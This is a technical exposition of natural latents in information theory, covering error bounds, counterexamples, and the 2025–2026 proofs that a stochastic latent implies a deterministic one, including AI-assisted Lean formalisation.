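The average redundancy error is H(Λ') minus the average of I(Xi;Λ'), so for a fixed entropy, the error is lower when the latent shares more information with each observable. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests searching for natural latents by making the sum of the I(Xi;Λ) large while keeping H(Λ) small. The post argues that this is probably easier to compute than using the mediation and redundancy conditions directly.

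Under weak redundancy, the number of observables matters a great deal. Write wj for the uncertainty about Λ' that remains when only Xj is missing. Then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ w1 + w2 + ... + wn + (n−1) × (mediation error of Λ).

The proof starts with Λ and reveals the observables one at a time. The argument from the second step of the chain-rule proof shows that Xj adds at most wj to the information about Λ', plus the information Xj shares with the observables still to come, given everything revealed so far. That shared information is at most the mediation error, and it is zero for the last observable. Each wj already includes any uncertainty about Λ' that remains at the end, so the bound needs no extra term for it. With n = 2, the formula reduces to the original theorem.

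The factor of n in the redundancy errors is necessary. Suppose n independent observables each have entropy ε, Λ is a constant, and Λ' is the complete list (X1,...,Xn). The constant mediates exactly because the observables are independent. If Xj is missing, it is the only unknown part of the list, so each weak error is ε. But the constant gives no information about the list, so H(Λ'|Λ) = nε.

For instance, suppose a building has 1,000 independent alarms, and each goes off on a given day with a probability of about 0.00086, so each has an entropy of 0.01 bits. Someone who has checked 999 of them is missing only 0.01 bits of the day's full record. Someone who has checked none is missing 10 bits, and their best guess, that no alarm went off, is right only about 42% of the time. The full record and a constant are both exact mediators, so both are approximate natural latents in the weak sense,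 with no error above 0.01 bits. Approximate uniqueness itself therefore gets weaker as n grows, and no better proof could avoid this.

The factor of n−1 in front of the mediation error can't be removed either. Take 999 independent fair bits and add a parity bit, which is 1 if the number of ones among them is odd and 0 otherwise. Any 999 of these 1,000 bits determine the remaining one, so if Λ' is the full string, all its weak errors are exactly zero. A constant has a mediation error of only 1 bit, because the entropies of the separate bits add up to 1,000 bits and the entropy of the whole string is 999. But the constant gives no information about the string, so all 999 bits are still missing, which is n−1 times the mediation error.

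In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell described their bound for n observables as "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size". Their proof combines n diagrams, one for each observable that might be missing, so it adds up n errors. The 2025 paper repeats the point for 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias, even though its final version defines redundancy in the strong sense, for which the theorem has no factor of n. The remark still makes sense for the die, because the separate rolls satisfy only the weak condition.

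To fix this, they group the rolls into two halves, which leaves only three terms in the bound. They expect this to make the bound much better, but they don't calculate by how much.

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Let Λ be the bias, which mediates exactly, and let Λ' be the side that came up more often, with a tie again counting as heads. If one flip is missing, the majority is in doubt only if the other 999 include exactly 499 heads. This happens with probability 1 in 1,000, and the missing flip then provides almost exactly one bit of information about Λ', so each weak error is about 0.001 bits. Adding up 1,000 of them gives a bound of about 1 bit, which is useless because Λ' has only 1 bit of entropy. More flips would not help, since each error shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the number of errors grows in proportion to n.

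If we now group the flips into two halves, each half leaves about 0.041 bits of doubt about the overall majority, so the bound is about 0.08 bits. The true value of H(Λ'|Λ) is about 0.041 bits, as it was for Carol's first batch. Each redundancy error is about 40 times as large as before, but there are only two instead of 1,000. This bound also shrinks with more data, in proportion to 1/√n.

Grouping never increases the mediation error, because it only removes the dependence inside each group from the total. The grouped error therefore doesn't measure whether the latent explains that dependence. This hardly matters for rolls of a die, since the bias connects any two rolls in the same way, but it matters a lot for the four readings of U and V. With the readings of U in one group and those of V in the other, the natural latent is a constant, which doesn't explain why the readings inside each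 group always agree.

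## How far apart two good candidates can be

If all the errors of two latents are at most ε, each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. Some very simple pairs of latents reach this limit exactly.

### Pairs that differ by the full 3ε

Let A, B and C be independent variables, each with entropy ε, and let X1 = (A,C) and X2 = (B,C). For example, each variable could record whether a different alarm goes off today, where one listener hears alarms A and C and another hears B and C.

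C is an exact natural latent. Either listener can report it, and once we know it, all that remains is A and B, which are independent. But if we allow errors of up to ε, many other variables qualify too:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given X1 | Redundancy, given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | ε | 0 | 0 |
| (A,C), a copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | ε |
| (A,B) | ε | ε | ε |
| (A,B,C) | 0 | ε | ε |

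Someone who knows only the constant is missing all 3ε bits of (A,B,C), the most the bound allows. The latent (A,B) contains exactly what the listeners don't share, so it has no information in common with C, yet none of its errors exceeds ε.

The constant is missing ε bits of the information in C, the most that its mediation error allows. The candidate (A,B,C) contains 2ε bits beyond those in C, the most that its two redundancy errors allow.

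In this example the gap goes only one way, since (A,B,C) determines a constant. Two independent copies of each variable give a gap of 3ε in both directions. The data are then X1 = (A1,A2,C1,C2) and X2 = (B1,B2,C1,C2), Alice's latent is (A1,B1,C1), and Bob's is (A2,B2,C2). Both are approximate natural latents of the same data, with every error exactly ε. But they are independent, so each leaves 3ε bits of the other unknown.

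The problem is usually less serious than in this example, where the latents contain hardly any information. Suppose both observables also contain D, a string of 100 random bits, and Alice and Bob both add D to their latents. None of the errors change. With ε = 0.01, each latent now has 100.03 bits, and the other lacks only 0.03 of them, about 0.03% of the total.

A comment under Alfred and Jeremy's post uses the same kind of construction on a larger scale. X1 and X2 are strings of 2k random bits, with identical first halves and independent second halves. The commenter wanted to show that an exact natural latent (the common half) can exist even when a constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2 all have an error of k bits. This blocked a line of proof that Alfred and Jeremy had tried. With a tolerance of k bits, a constant and the complete data both qualify as approximate natural latents, and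 they differ by 3k bits.

### Ties in the noisy bit

With the alarms, we could choose the latent with the lowest errors, which is C. We can't do this with the noisy bit, where X2 is a copy of the fair coin X1, flipped with probability p, because no single latent has the lowest errors.

A copy of X1 and a copy of X2 each have one redundancy error of h(p), the entropy of the flip, and no other error. The two latents also differ by h(p), the most the bound allows. h(p) is 0.081 bits at p = 0.01 and 0.469 bits at p = 0.1. So one observer could treat the sent bit as what the observables have in common, and another could choose the received bit with the same errors.

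A constant's only error is its mediation error of 1 − h(p), which is large when p is small and shrinks as the line gets noisier. Near p = 0.11, h(p) is half a bit, so the constant and the two copies all have a largest error of half a bit. An empty latent then ties with a latent that contains one bit, so two candidates with the same score can differ by a whole bit. At that level of error, we can't tell from the scores whether the observables have a concept in common.

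The noisy bit has no exact natural latent, so every candidate falls short in some way. For p = 0.1, the two bits share 0.531 bits of information, but the simplest variable that explains all their dependence must carry 0.873 bits of information about them (*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, 2026).

Whether another function of the data can score better than both the constant and the copies depends on how we combine the three errors into a score. Alfred and Jeremy add them up. The constant and the copies have only one nonzero error each, so they still tie near p = 0.11, and no other function of the two bits has a lower sum. A comment under *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026), which the commenter attributes to the AI model Claude Opus 5, contains a short argument for the main step in proving this.

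The four possible outcomes can be arranged in a square, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. The four pairs of neighbours form a loop. If a latent takes different values on two neighbours in a row, X1 alone doesn't determine its value there, which adds h(p)/2 to the redundancy errors. Two neighbours in a column with different values add the same amount, because X2 alone doesn't determine the latent. A latent that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the loop, so its redundancy errors add up to at least h(p). A copy of either bit has redundancy errors that add up to exactly h(p), and it has no mediation error.

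The result is different if we compare the largest errors instead of the sums. The latent indicating whether both bits are 1 has half the largest error of a copy. It changes value in only one row and one column, so its redundancy error is h(p)/2 for each observable. Its mediation error is much smaller, about 0.00007 bits at p = 0.01 and 0.007 bits at p = 0.1.

But this replaces one tie with another, because the latent that indicates whether both bits are 0 has exactly the same errors. The two latents differ by 0.071 bits at p = 0.01 and by 0.376 bits at p = 0.1. As the noise increases, the constant latent becomes as good as these two, and near p = 0.174 all three have a largest error of a third of a bit.

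Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the data leaves P unchanged but turns one of these latents into the other, so any score calculated from P alone is the same for both. The same is true of the copies of X1 and X2, since swapping the observables also leaves P unchanged.

### A million bits, once in a blue moon

The gaps so far have been small amounts of information that could appear on any day or with any coin flip. The same average gap can also come from an enormous difference that almost never occurs.

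Suppose two machines each produce a string of a million random bits. They normally work independently, but with probability δ = 2^(−50) a fault makes both produce the same random string. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) introduced a mixture of this kind to study two observers whose predictions differ slightly. The same problem arises here even though all observers agree on the distribution, including the faults.

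One candidate is a constant. The other is the string itself if the two outputs match, and "nothing" if they don't. We can call it the match latent. The errors, in bits, are:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, for each observable |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 8.9 × 10^(−10) | 0 |
| The match latent | less than 2^(−999,999) | 4.6 × 10^(−14) |

The constant leaves all the dependence unexplained, but there is very little of it on average, about a million bits multiplied by 2^(−50). The match latent has a small redundancy error because someone who sees only the first string can't tell whether the second one matches it. That is a yes-or-no question whose answer is almost certainly no, so its entropy is only h(δ). (Two independent strings could also match by chance, but the probability of that is 2^(−1,000,000).)

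Someone who knows only the constant has an average uncertainty of about 8.9 × 10^(−10) bits about the match latent, and the bound gives almost exactly the same value. By this measure the two latents are almost identical, and a person who always guessed "nothing" would be wrong in only about one in 10^15 draws. Yet when the machines fail, the match latent contains a million bits about what they produced, while the constant contains none. At a billion draws per second, they would fail about once every 13 days.

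This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem limits an average, which weights each difference by its probability. The averaged quantity is log2(1/P[λ'|λ]), the number of bits needed to state the value of Λ' in a particular case once we know Λ. It is never negative, so a case with probability q contributes at most 3ε to the average, and the average within that case can be as large as 3ε/q. To guarantee at most one bit there, ε must be at most q/3, and the constant's error is about three million times that limit.

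Two good candidates can be this far apart even when an exact natural latent exists. The example has none, because every pair of strings is possible. But suppose that a warning light on each machine comes on whenever the fault occurs, and that each observable includes its machine's light. The light together with the repeated string (if there is one) is then an exact natural latent. The constant's mediation error is still about 8.9 × 10^(−10) bits, so the constant is still a very good approximate natural latent, even though it carries no information about the fault.

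The numbers can be less extreme. Suppose two instruments at a chemical plant each record 500 bits a day. The two records are random and independent on ordinary days, but on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, an accident makes them identical. The constant has a mediation error of about 0.049 bits, and the match latent has redundancy errors of about 0.0015 bits. An engineer who set the tolerance at 0.05 bits would accept both, though only the match latent contains any information about accidents.

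In the comments on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a reader interested in AI alignment worried that several concepts that work very differently could all fit the same natural latent, making it hard to tell which one people mean. Another reader replied, fairly, that the post doesn't show this, because its two latents belong to observers with different distributions. But the first reader's worry is justified when there is a single distribution, because the constant and the match latent are then both approximately natural for everyone.

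### What it means for two latents to be close

The theorem limits the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about one approximate natural latent once you know another, so you can usually guess one from the other. This uncertainty is always at least twice the probability that the best guess is wrong, so that probability is at most 1.5ε. For ε = 0.01, the best guess is right at least 98.5% of the time, a little better than the 97.9% from the simpler formula used earlier.

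People who say that two concepts are nearly the same often mean that most of the content of one is also in the other. Whether that is true depends on the size of the latent as well as the size of the gap. Alice's and Bob's alarm latents differed by 0.03 bits both before and after we added the string D, but those 0.03 bits were all of their content before and almost none of it afterwards.

We can work out how much two candidates must have in common. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), which is mostly about Gaussian variables, derives an identity between the errors that holds for any distribution. If Λ' is a function of the data, it can be written as

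H(Λ') = I(X1;X2) − (mediation error of Λ') + (sum of the redundancy errors of Λ').

The theorem says that H(Λ'|Λ) is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the same two redundancy errors. When we subtract one from the other, the redundancy errors cancel, which leaves

I(Λ;Λ') ≥ I(X1;X2) − (mediation error of Λ) − (mediation error of Λ').

Two candidates share at least as much information as the observables share, minus the two candidates' mediation errors. For the two copies in the noisy bit, both mediation errors are zero, so the copies must share at least 1 − h(p) bits, and they share exactly that many. If we know only that every error is at most ε, two candidates that are functions of the data can be independent only if the observables share at most 2ε bits. In the example with two copies of each alarm, the observables share exactly 2ε bits.

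The same two formulas limit the fraction of one latent that can be missing from the other. When the observables share at least 2ε bits, this fraction is at most 3ε/(I(X1;X2) + ε), and the alarm latents with D added reach that limit. If ε is 1% of the information the observables share, at most about 3% of a latent can be missing. The limit rises to about 27% when ε is 10% of the shared information, and to 100% when ε is 50%.

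A fixed tolerance in bits also works less well as systems grow, as a comment under *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) points out. Let X1 be a string of n random bits and X2 a copy in which each bit is flipped independently with probability 0.1. If we tolerate errors of up to half a bit, a copy of any single bit of X1 is an approximate redund, with an error of 0.469 bits. The n such copies are independent of one another. A latent that contains two of them has an error of 0.938 bits, which exceeds the tolerance, although its error per bit is no higher than that of either one alone.

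The commenter tentatively suggests judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared information. In this example, the fraction is about 53% for a single bit and for the whole string, so the size of the system no longer matters. (A copy of a single bit is not a natural latent when n is greater than 1, because it leaves the other bits correlated.)

Measuring the gap as a fraction also exposes the problem with the constant in the machine example, since the constant lacks 100% of the match latent. But this doesn't always work for rare events. Suppose the two machines also display the same 100 random bits on every draw. One candidate is those 100 bits, and the other is the same bits plus the match latent. The first lacks less than one part in 10^11 of the second, but when the fault occurs, it still lacks a million bits. Any measure that averages over all cases before comparing can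 miss a difference like this.

Agreement in each individual case is a much stronger requirement, and the theorem guarantees it only when the errors are exactly zero. Even then, it can fail on events with probability zero. The distinction matters for one of the systems where Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents, a random step-by-step process in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same for a long time while the rest gets scrambled. The part that stays the same should then be an approximate natural latent between the starting and ending states.

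Suppose a bit in a computer's memory has a one in a million chance of being corrupted over a year. The bit at the start of the year and the bit at the end are both excellent latents, and they differ by only about 0.00002 bits on average. For almost any purpose, it makes no difference which one we mean by "the stored bit". But the distinction matters if we want to know whether the memory has been corrupted, because then we are looking for the rare cases in which the two have opposite values.

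If we know in advance which rare case matters, we can apply the theorem to the distribution of the data given that case, because the theorem holds for any distribution. If both latents have small errors under that distribution, they must also be close on average in that case. Ideally, each observable alone shows whether the case has occurred, because choosing cases by comparing the observables can create a dependence between them. Suppose each instrument at the chemical plant also records whether there has been an accident. On accident days the two records share 500 bits, so the constant's mediation error is 500 bits instead of 0.049, and the engineer would reject the constant.

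## Latents that contain noise

Two latents can satisfy the stochastic conditions exactly and still differ by any amount. Take the original table of blocks, where the block label is an exact natural latent. Let Alice's latent be the label plus a die roll, and let Bob's be the label plus a different die roll, with both rolls independent of the data and of each other. X1 and X2 are still independent given Alice's latent. Anyone who has seen X1 knows the block and nothing about Alice's die, and seeing X2 doesn't change that. The same holds for Bob's latent, so all the stochastic errors are zero for both, but each latent leaves log2 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of the other unknown. If Alice's latent included a million fair coin flips instead of the die roll, Bob's would leave a million bits of it unknown.

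Wentworth and Lorell give an example in a June 2024 addendum to their original post. One natural latent of 1,000 coin flips might be the coin's bias, and another might be the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033.

### What two noisy latents have in common

Alice's and Bob's latents are still interchangeable for predicting the data. Once Alice knows the value of hers, learning Bob's tells her nothing more about X, the pair (X1, X2). This has an approximate version with the same form as the theorem for deterministic latents:

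I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';X1|X2).

The right side is the mediation error of Λ plus the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ'. The left side counts only the information in Λ' about the data, so a die roll doesn't add to it.

The proof assumes that Λ and Λ' are independent given X. By the chain rule, the left side is I(Λ';X1|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1,Λ). For the second of these terms,

I(Λ';X2|X1,Λ) ≤ I(Λ';X2,Λ|X1)
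= I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';Λ|X1,X2),

and the last term is zero by assumption. The other term, I(Λ';X1|Λ), is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ), as in the earlier chain-rule proof. Repeating the argument with X1 and X2 swapped shows that I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ) is at most I(Λ';X1|X2).

The assumption excludes latents that share noise, such as the earlier pair in which one contains a coin flip and the other records whether that flip matches some bit of X. The second latent has no redundancy error, but the two latents together determine the bit. Wentworth and Lorell rule this out by resampling the latent, drawing a new value from P[Λ|X] independently of everything else. The new variable has the same joint distribution with X, and hence the same errors, but its noise is independent of the other latent's.

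### The standard form

We can remove unrelated noise from a latent by replacing each value λ with the distribution it implies for the data, P[X|Λ=λ]. Wentworth and Lorell call the result the standard form of the latent.

In the table of blocks, the label together with a die roll has twelve values. The six that include block A all imply the same distribution over the table, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 for the four cells of A. The standard form merges these six values into one, and does the same for B. This also works when the noise isn't a separate component. For example, if Bob writes down a die roll and the sum of the roll and the temperature, his standard form depends only on the temperature.

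Statisticians would call the standard form a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary of Λ that keeps all its information about X. Replacing Λ with it doesn't change the mediation error or either stochastic redundancy error. In the exact case, it also removes the freedom to relabel, because each value is a distribution over data that Alice and Bob both know. They end up with the same two distributions and don't need a dictionary.

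This is less helpful when the noise is slightly related to the data. Suppose Alice appends a coin flip to the block label, and the coin lands heads with probability 51% when X1 is odd and 49% when it is even. Her latent's total error is then less than 0.0003 bits. But heads and tails now give slightly different distributions for X1. In block A, for instance, heads raises the probability that X1 = 1 from 33.3% to 34.2%. The standard form therefore keeps heads and tails separate, and the plain block label leaves nearly a full bit of the standard form unknown.

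Wentworth and Lorell describe the standard form as approximately unique when the errors are small. That is right if it means that two observers' predictions about the data will usually be close, but this closeness doesn't bound the entropy of one latent given the other.

### Limiting the noise directly

The 2024 addendum solves this by adding a requirement that the data nearly determine the latent, so that H(Λ'|X) is small. Wentworth and Lorell prove with diagrams that two such latents are approximately isomorphic. We can get the same result from the previous bound. Since H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X|Λ) + H(Λ'|X,Λ), and the last term is at most H(Λ'|X),

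H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';X1|X2) + H(Λ'|X).

If the first three terms are at most ε and the last is at most δ, the gap is at most 3ε + δ. Treating Λ' as a deterministic latent would give 3ε + 2δ, because each deterministic redundancy error includes H(Λ'|X). The difference comes from the assumption that the two latents share no noise.

Whether δ is small often depends on how precisely we state the latent. One possible latent for Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, with all biases equally likely beforehand, is a bias drawn from the posterior distribution given all 2,000 flips. If we round it to the nearest tenth, about 0.23 bits of it remain unknown given the data. If we round it to the nearest thousandth, about 5 bits remain unknown, and two people who each drew their own value would rarely get the same one. The coarser latent is much closer to being unique, but it explains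 less of the dependence between the batches.

A month after the addendum, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* added the extra requirement to the definition. This raised the question of whether excluding noisy latents loses anything.

### Noise can lower the errors

It can help to include some noise. In the noisy bit with p = 0.11, a copy of X1 and a constant each have a total error of half a bit, and no function of the two bits has a lower total. But consider a latent that depends on the bits as follows. If they agree, Λ takes their common value with probability 95% and the opposite value otherwise. If they disagree, Λ is the result of a fair coin toss. The stochastic errors, in bits, are:

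| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given X1 | Redundancy, given X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The noisy latent | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.275 |

Alfred and Jeremy found numerically that the best latents for the noisy bit have this form. The noise nearly halves the total error in the table. Under the deterministic conditions, the same latent would have a total error of about one bit, because either observable alone leaves 0.467 bits of the latent unknown.

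If noise could reduce the errors a thousandfold in some other system, Alice might have a stochastic natural latent with very small errors, while every deterministic latent had much larger ones. The uniqueness theorem for deterministic latents would then not apply to that system.

In the exact case, whenever a stochastic natural latent Λ exists, a deterministic one does too. Exact stochastic redundancy makes the distribution of Λ the same in every cell of a block, so Λ contains no information about X beyond the block. X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, and they remain independent if we also condition on the block, which is a function of X1. Because Λ adds no information about X once we know the block, X1 and X2 are also independent given the block alone. The block label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent.

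Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the approximate version is also true, and in *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025) they offered a reward for a proof. A comment on the problem describes a coin with its bias written on a label as a binary number. Someone flips the coin 200 times and then another 200 times, and X1 and X2 are the numbers of heads in the first and second sets of flips. The commenter suggests that the full label is a stochastic natural latent and that its first bit, which roughly indicates whether heads are more likely than tails, is a deterministic one.

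The first bit of the label is easy to guess from either batch. But if every bias is equally likely, the batches share about 2.7 bits of information, of which the first bit leaves about 1.8 unexplained. Keeping more bits of the label would improve mediation but make the latent harder to guess from each batch. A proof has to show that some compromise between the two is always good enough.

### The proof of August 2025

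Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They claimed that if a latent's stochastic errors are all at most ε, then a deterministic latent exists with errors of at most about 9ε.

The proof begins by resampling Λ from X2 alone, which means drawing a new value from P[Λ|X2]. The new latent has no redundancy error given X2, because X1 has no further influence on it. The claim was that its other two errors stay within a constant factor of the original ones.

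The next step is to move to a Pareto-optimal latent, one where reducing any of the three errors would increase another. At this optimum, with the error given X2 held at zero, any two values of the latent that can both occur with the same X2 imply the same distribution for X1. Merging two such values leaves the mediation error unchanged and can't increase the redundancy errors. Once all such values are merged, each value of X2 is compatible with only one value of the latent, so X2 determines the latent. The latent then contains no noise, and its stochastic and deterministic errors are equal.

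The merging argument works only for Pareto-optimal latents with one redundancy error exactly zero, so the whole proof depends on resampling. Wentworth and Lorell had proved separately, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), that if both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the resampled latent has an error of at most 9ε given X1.

The argument for this replaces Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability and is otherwise constant, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. It then approximates each small Kullback-Leibler divergence by twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)², so an error of ε corresponds to a distance of √(ε/2). Three steps of this length connect the two distributions being compared, so the distance between them is at most 3√(ε/2), which corresponds to an error of at most 9ε.

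### The counterexample

Alfred and Jeremy found a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours. The Hellinger approximation is accurate only if the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q assign to each outcome is close to 1. Shrinking the errors multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If an outcome has probability z under P and a millionth of that under Q, the divergence is about 12.8z nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the approximation gives 2z, however small z is.

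They discovered the problem because they had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the original redundancy errors. With Lorell's help they strengthened the counterexample and showed that the ratio has no upper limit. One extreme case used probabilities as small as 10^(−91). Floating-point arithmetic was unreliable at this scale, so they had moved to exact symbolic software, and then found a bug in that software.

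The same thing happens in a smaller example with two smoke detectors that are almost always silent. With probability a both go off, and with probability a only the second goes off. Let X1 and X2 be the states of the first and second detectors, and let Λ be a copy of X1. Λ mediates perfectly and X1 determines it, so its only error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains given X2. The second detector goes off with probability 2a, and when it does, the first is equally likely to have gone off or not. The error is therefore 2a bits.

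Now resample Λ from X2. If the second detector is silent, the new latent is 0. If it goes off, the new latent is a fair coin toss. Someone who knows only that the first detector is silent gives the value 1 a probability of about a/2. If they then learn that the second has gone off, this rises to ½. The second detector rarely goes off alone, but when it does, the change is enormous. For a = 2^(−40), the error given X1 is 10.1 times the original error, and for a = 2^(−400) it is 100 times. The ratio grows by about a quarter every time we halve a. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but we can give the missing combinations extremely small probabilities without noticeably changing the errors.)

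Since Λ has no mediation error here, adding the mediation condition to the assumptions would not rescue the theorem.

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell rewrote their paper for deterministic latents, believing they could do so "without sacrificing generality". They later added a note that the proof of this had failed, so they no longer had a guarantee that a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one. The uniqueness theorem for deterministic latents doesn't depend on that proof.

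### A factor of about two in searches

The counterexample disproves the resampling step, but the conjecture could still be true and provable another way. In the smoke detector example, the original Λ is already deterministic, so no conversion is needed.

Alfred and Jeremy looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself by computing the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many distributions and comparing their total errors. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports that the best deterministic total never seemed to be more than twice the best stochastic one. For the noisy bit, once p exceeds ¼, the best stochastic latent they found and the best deterministic one are both constant, so noise in the latent no longer reduces the error.

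In their later post, Alfred and Jeremy put the largest ratio at about 1.82, which is the ratio between 0.500 and 0.275 in the table for p = 0.11. They came close to a proof for the noisy bit. They wrote the best stochastic latent as a root of a degree-six polynomial and showed that every small change makes it worse, but they didn't prove that no very different latent does better. For two binary variables in general, they found no ratio above 1.82, and for two variables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. Larger variables were harder to search because the optimiser kept getting stuck at local optima.

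These searches were decent evidence, but they covered very small variables, and the resampling theorem had also appeared to hold in numerical tests. Its true factor had been estimated from a plot to be about 8.

Alfred and Jeremy also tried to use the fact that a noisy latent can often be written as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is convex, a mixture's redundancy error is at most the average error of the latents in it. They needed an inequality in the other direction, to show that mixing can't reduce the errors too much. The versions they could prove had a factor that went to infinity in the cases that mattered.

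### Resampling with a different measure of error

At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a resampling theorem for a different error measure in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average M = (U+V)/2:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between U and V and shows you one sample from the chosen distribution. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the information that the sample gives you about the coin, so it cannot exceed one bit. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of the distances along any path between them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has neither property.

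Let ε1, ε2 and εmed be the Jensen-Shannon versions of the errors given X1, given X2, and for mediation. If we resample Λ from X1, the new latent has no error given X1, and its other errors satisfy

new error given X2 ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²,
new mediation error ≤ (2√ε1 + √εmed)².

The first inequality comes from a path of three steps. The first step, from the resampled distribution back to the original, adds at most √ε1. The second, from the original to the version in which the latent depends only on X2, adds at most √ε2. The third, from there to the X2-only version of the resampled latent, adds at most √ε1 because averaging over X1 can't increase the divergence.

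Lorell also gives a simpler bound of 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed) for every new error. When all three original errors equal ε, the sharper formulas give 9ε, the same factor as in the failed theorem.

In the smoke detector example, resampling from X2 makes the Jensen-Shannon error given X1 about 0.9 times the original error given X2, for any small a. The Kullback-Leibler ratio grows without limit because it includes the logarithm of a probability ratio. The Jensen-Shannon divergence limits how much any such ratio can contribute.

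One reader of the post traced the original failure to how the Kullback-Leibler divergence weights outcomes. The divergences in the assumptions are averages over the original distribution, but the one in the conclusion is an average over the resampled distribution, which can give much more weight to outcomes that were originally very unlikely. In the example, the first detector is never silent when Λ = 1, but after resampling this combination has probability a/2.

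Lorell wasn't sure whether to adopt the new measure everywhere, and said it looked somewhat ad hoc. A commenter on his post called the Kullback-Leibler divergence "pretty principled" because it measures the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. Jensen-Shannon errors also can't simply be inserted into the 3ε bound, which relies on the chain rule for entropy and on redundancy errors that are entropies. The theorem repaired the resampling step for one kind of error, but it didn't prove the conjecture for errors measured in bits.

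### The proof of August 2026

Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture in August 2026, in *Redux*, using the original errors in bits. It says that there is a universal constant C for which the following holds. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the data satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)
≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ. The size of the observables doesn't matter, and the same Γ works for every Λ. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771.

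He spent about a month trying ways to get large language models to write the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. He didn't publish the proof in ordinary prose, describing it as "not suitable for even impolite human company".

One reader worried that an AI system might have proved something subtly different from the intended theorem. Another reader had written a formal statement of the same conjecture before the post appeared, without using AI. This second reader connected Lorell's proof to their own statement with a little extra code, and the combined proof passed a checker designed to be harder to fool than the standard one. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a mistake in how Lorell stated it.

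The large constant severely limits what the theorem says about particular systems. Suppose each of a latent's three stochastic errors is 0.001 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 5.3 bits. But a constant always has a total error of I(X1;X2), so this is new information only if the observables share more than 5.3 bits. (A copy of either observable may do even better.)

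Readers soon lowered the constant. One used the AI model Fable to reach 698, and by late August 2026 it was 96, which would tighten the guarantee in this example to 0.29 bits. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2 to 5. His own tests repeatedly gave about 1.838, close to the ratio that Alfred and Jeremy had found. But a reader then posted a lower bound of 1.948, so some distributions are worse than any found in the earlier searches. The best possible constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96.

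We can combine the new theorem with the earlier bounds. Let s be the sum of the three stochastic errors of Λ. Γ then has a total deterministic error of at most Cs, and Λ is a mediator with an error of at most s, so

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ (C+1)s.

The noisy latent Λ therefore nearly determines Γ. I(Λ;X|Γ) is also at most (C+1)s, so Λ contains hardly any further information about the data once we know Γ. Apart from this small remainder, Λ consists of Γ and noise. The same Γ works for every noisy latent with small errors.

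### Why the theorem adds the errors together

The theorem compares the sums of the errors. One reader proposed a version that treats mediation separately, in which Γ must mediate at least as well as Λ and its redundancy error must be at most a constant times that of Λ. A reply under *Redux*, which its poster attributes to Claude Opus 5, shows that this version is false.

For the noisy bit with p = 0.1, let Λ equal X1 with probability 1% and be blank otherwise. Λ removes 1% of the 0.531 bits of dependence, so its mediation error is 99% of 0.531 bits. Its redundancy error is 1% of h(p), or 0.0047 bits. A constant doesn't qualify as Γ, since it removes none of the dependence. Any other function of the two bits has redundancy errors that add up to at least h(p) = 0.469 bits, which is 100 times the redundancy error of Λ. This ratio grows without bound as the probability that Λ equals X1 approaches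 zero.

The noisy latent achieves this by mixing a constant and a copy in any proportion, which a function of the data can't do. The mixture has no advantage when we add the errors together, because its total is the weighted average of the totals for the constant and the copy. The separate version also becomes possible again, at least for this family of examples, if Γ's mediation error may exceed Λ's by some fixed amount. The constant then qualifies whenever the copy makes up a small enough part of the mixture.

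The reply suggests a stronger theorem that would still avoid this problem, in which one multiplies the mediation errors on both sides by the same weight before adding them to the redundancy errors. Lorell's theorem is the case where the weight is 1.

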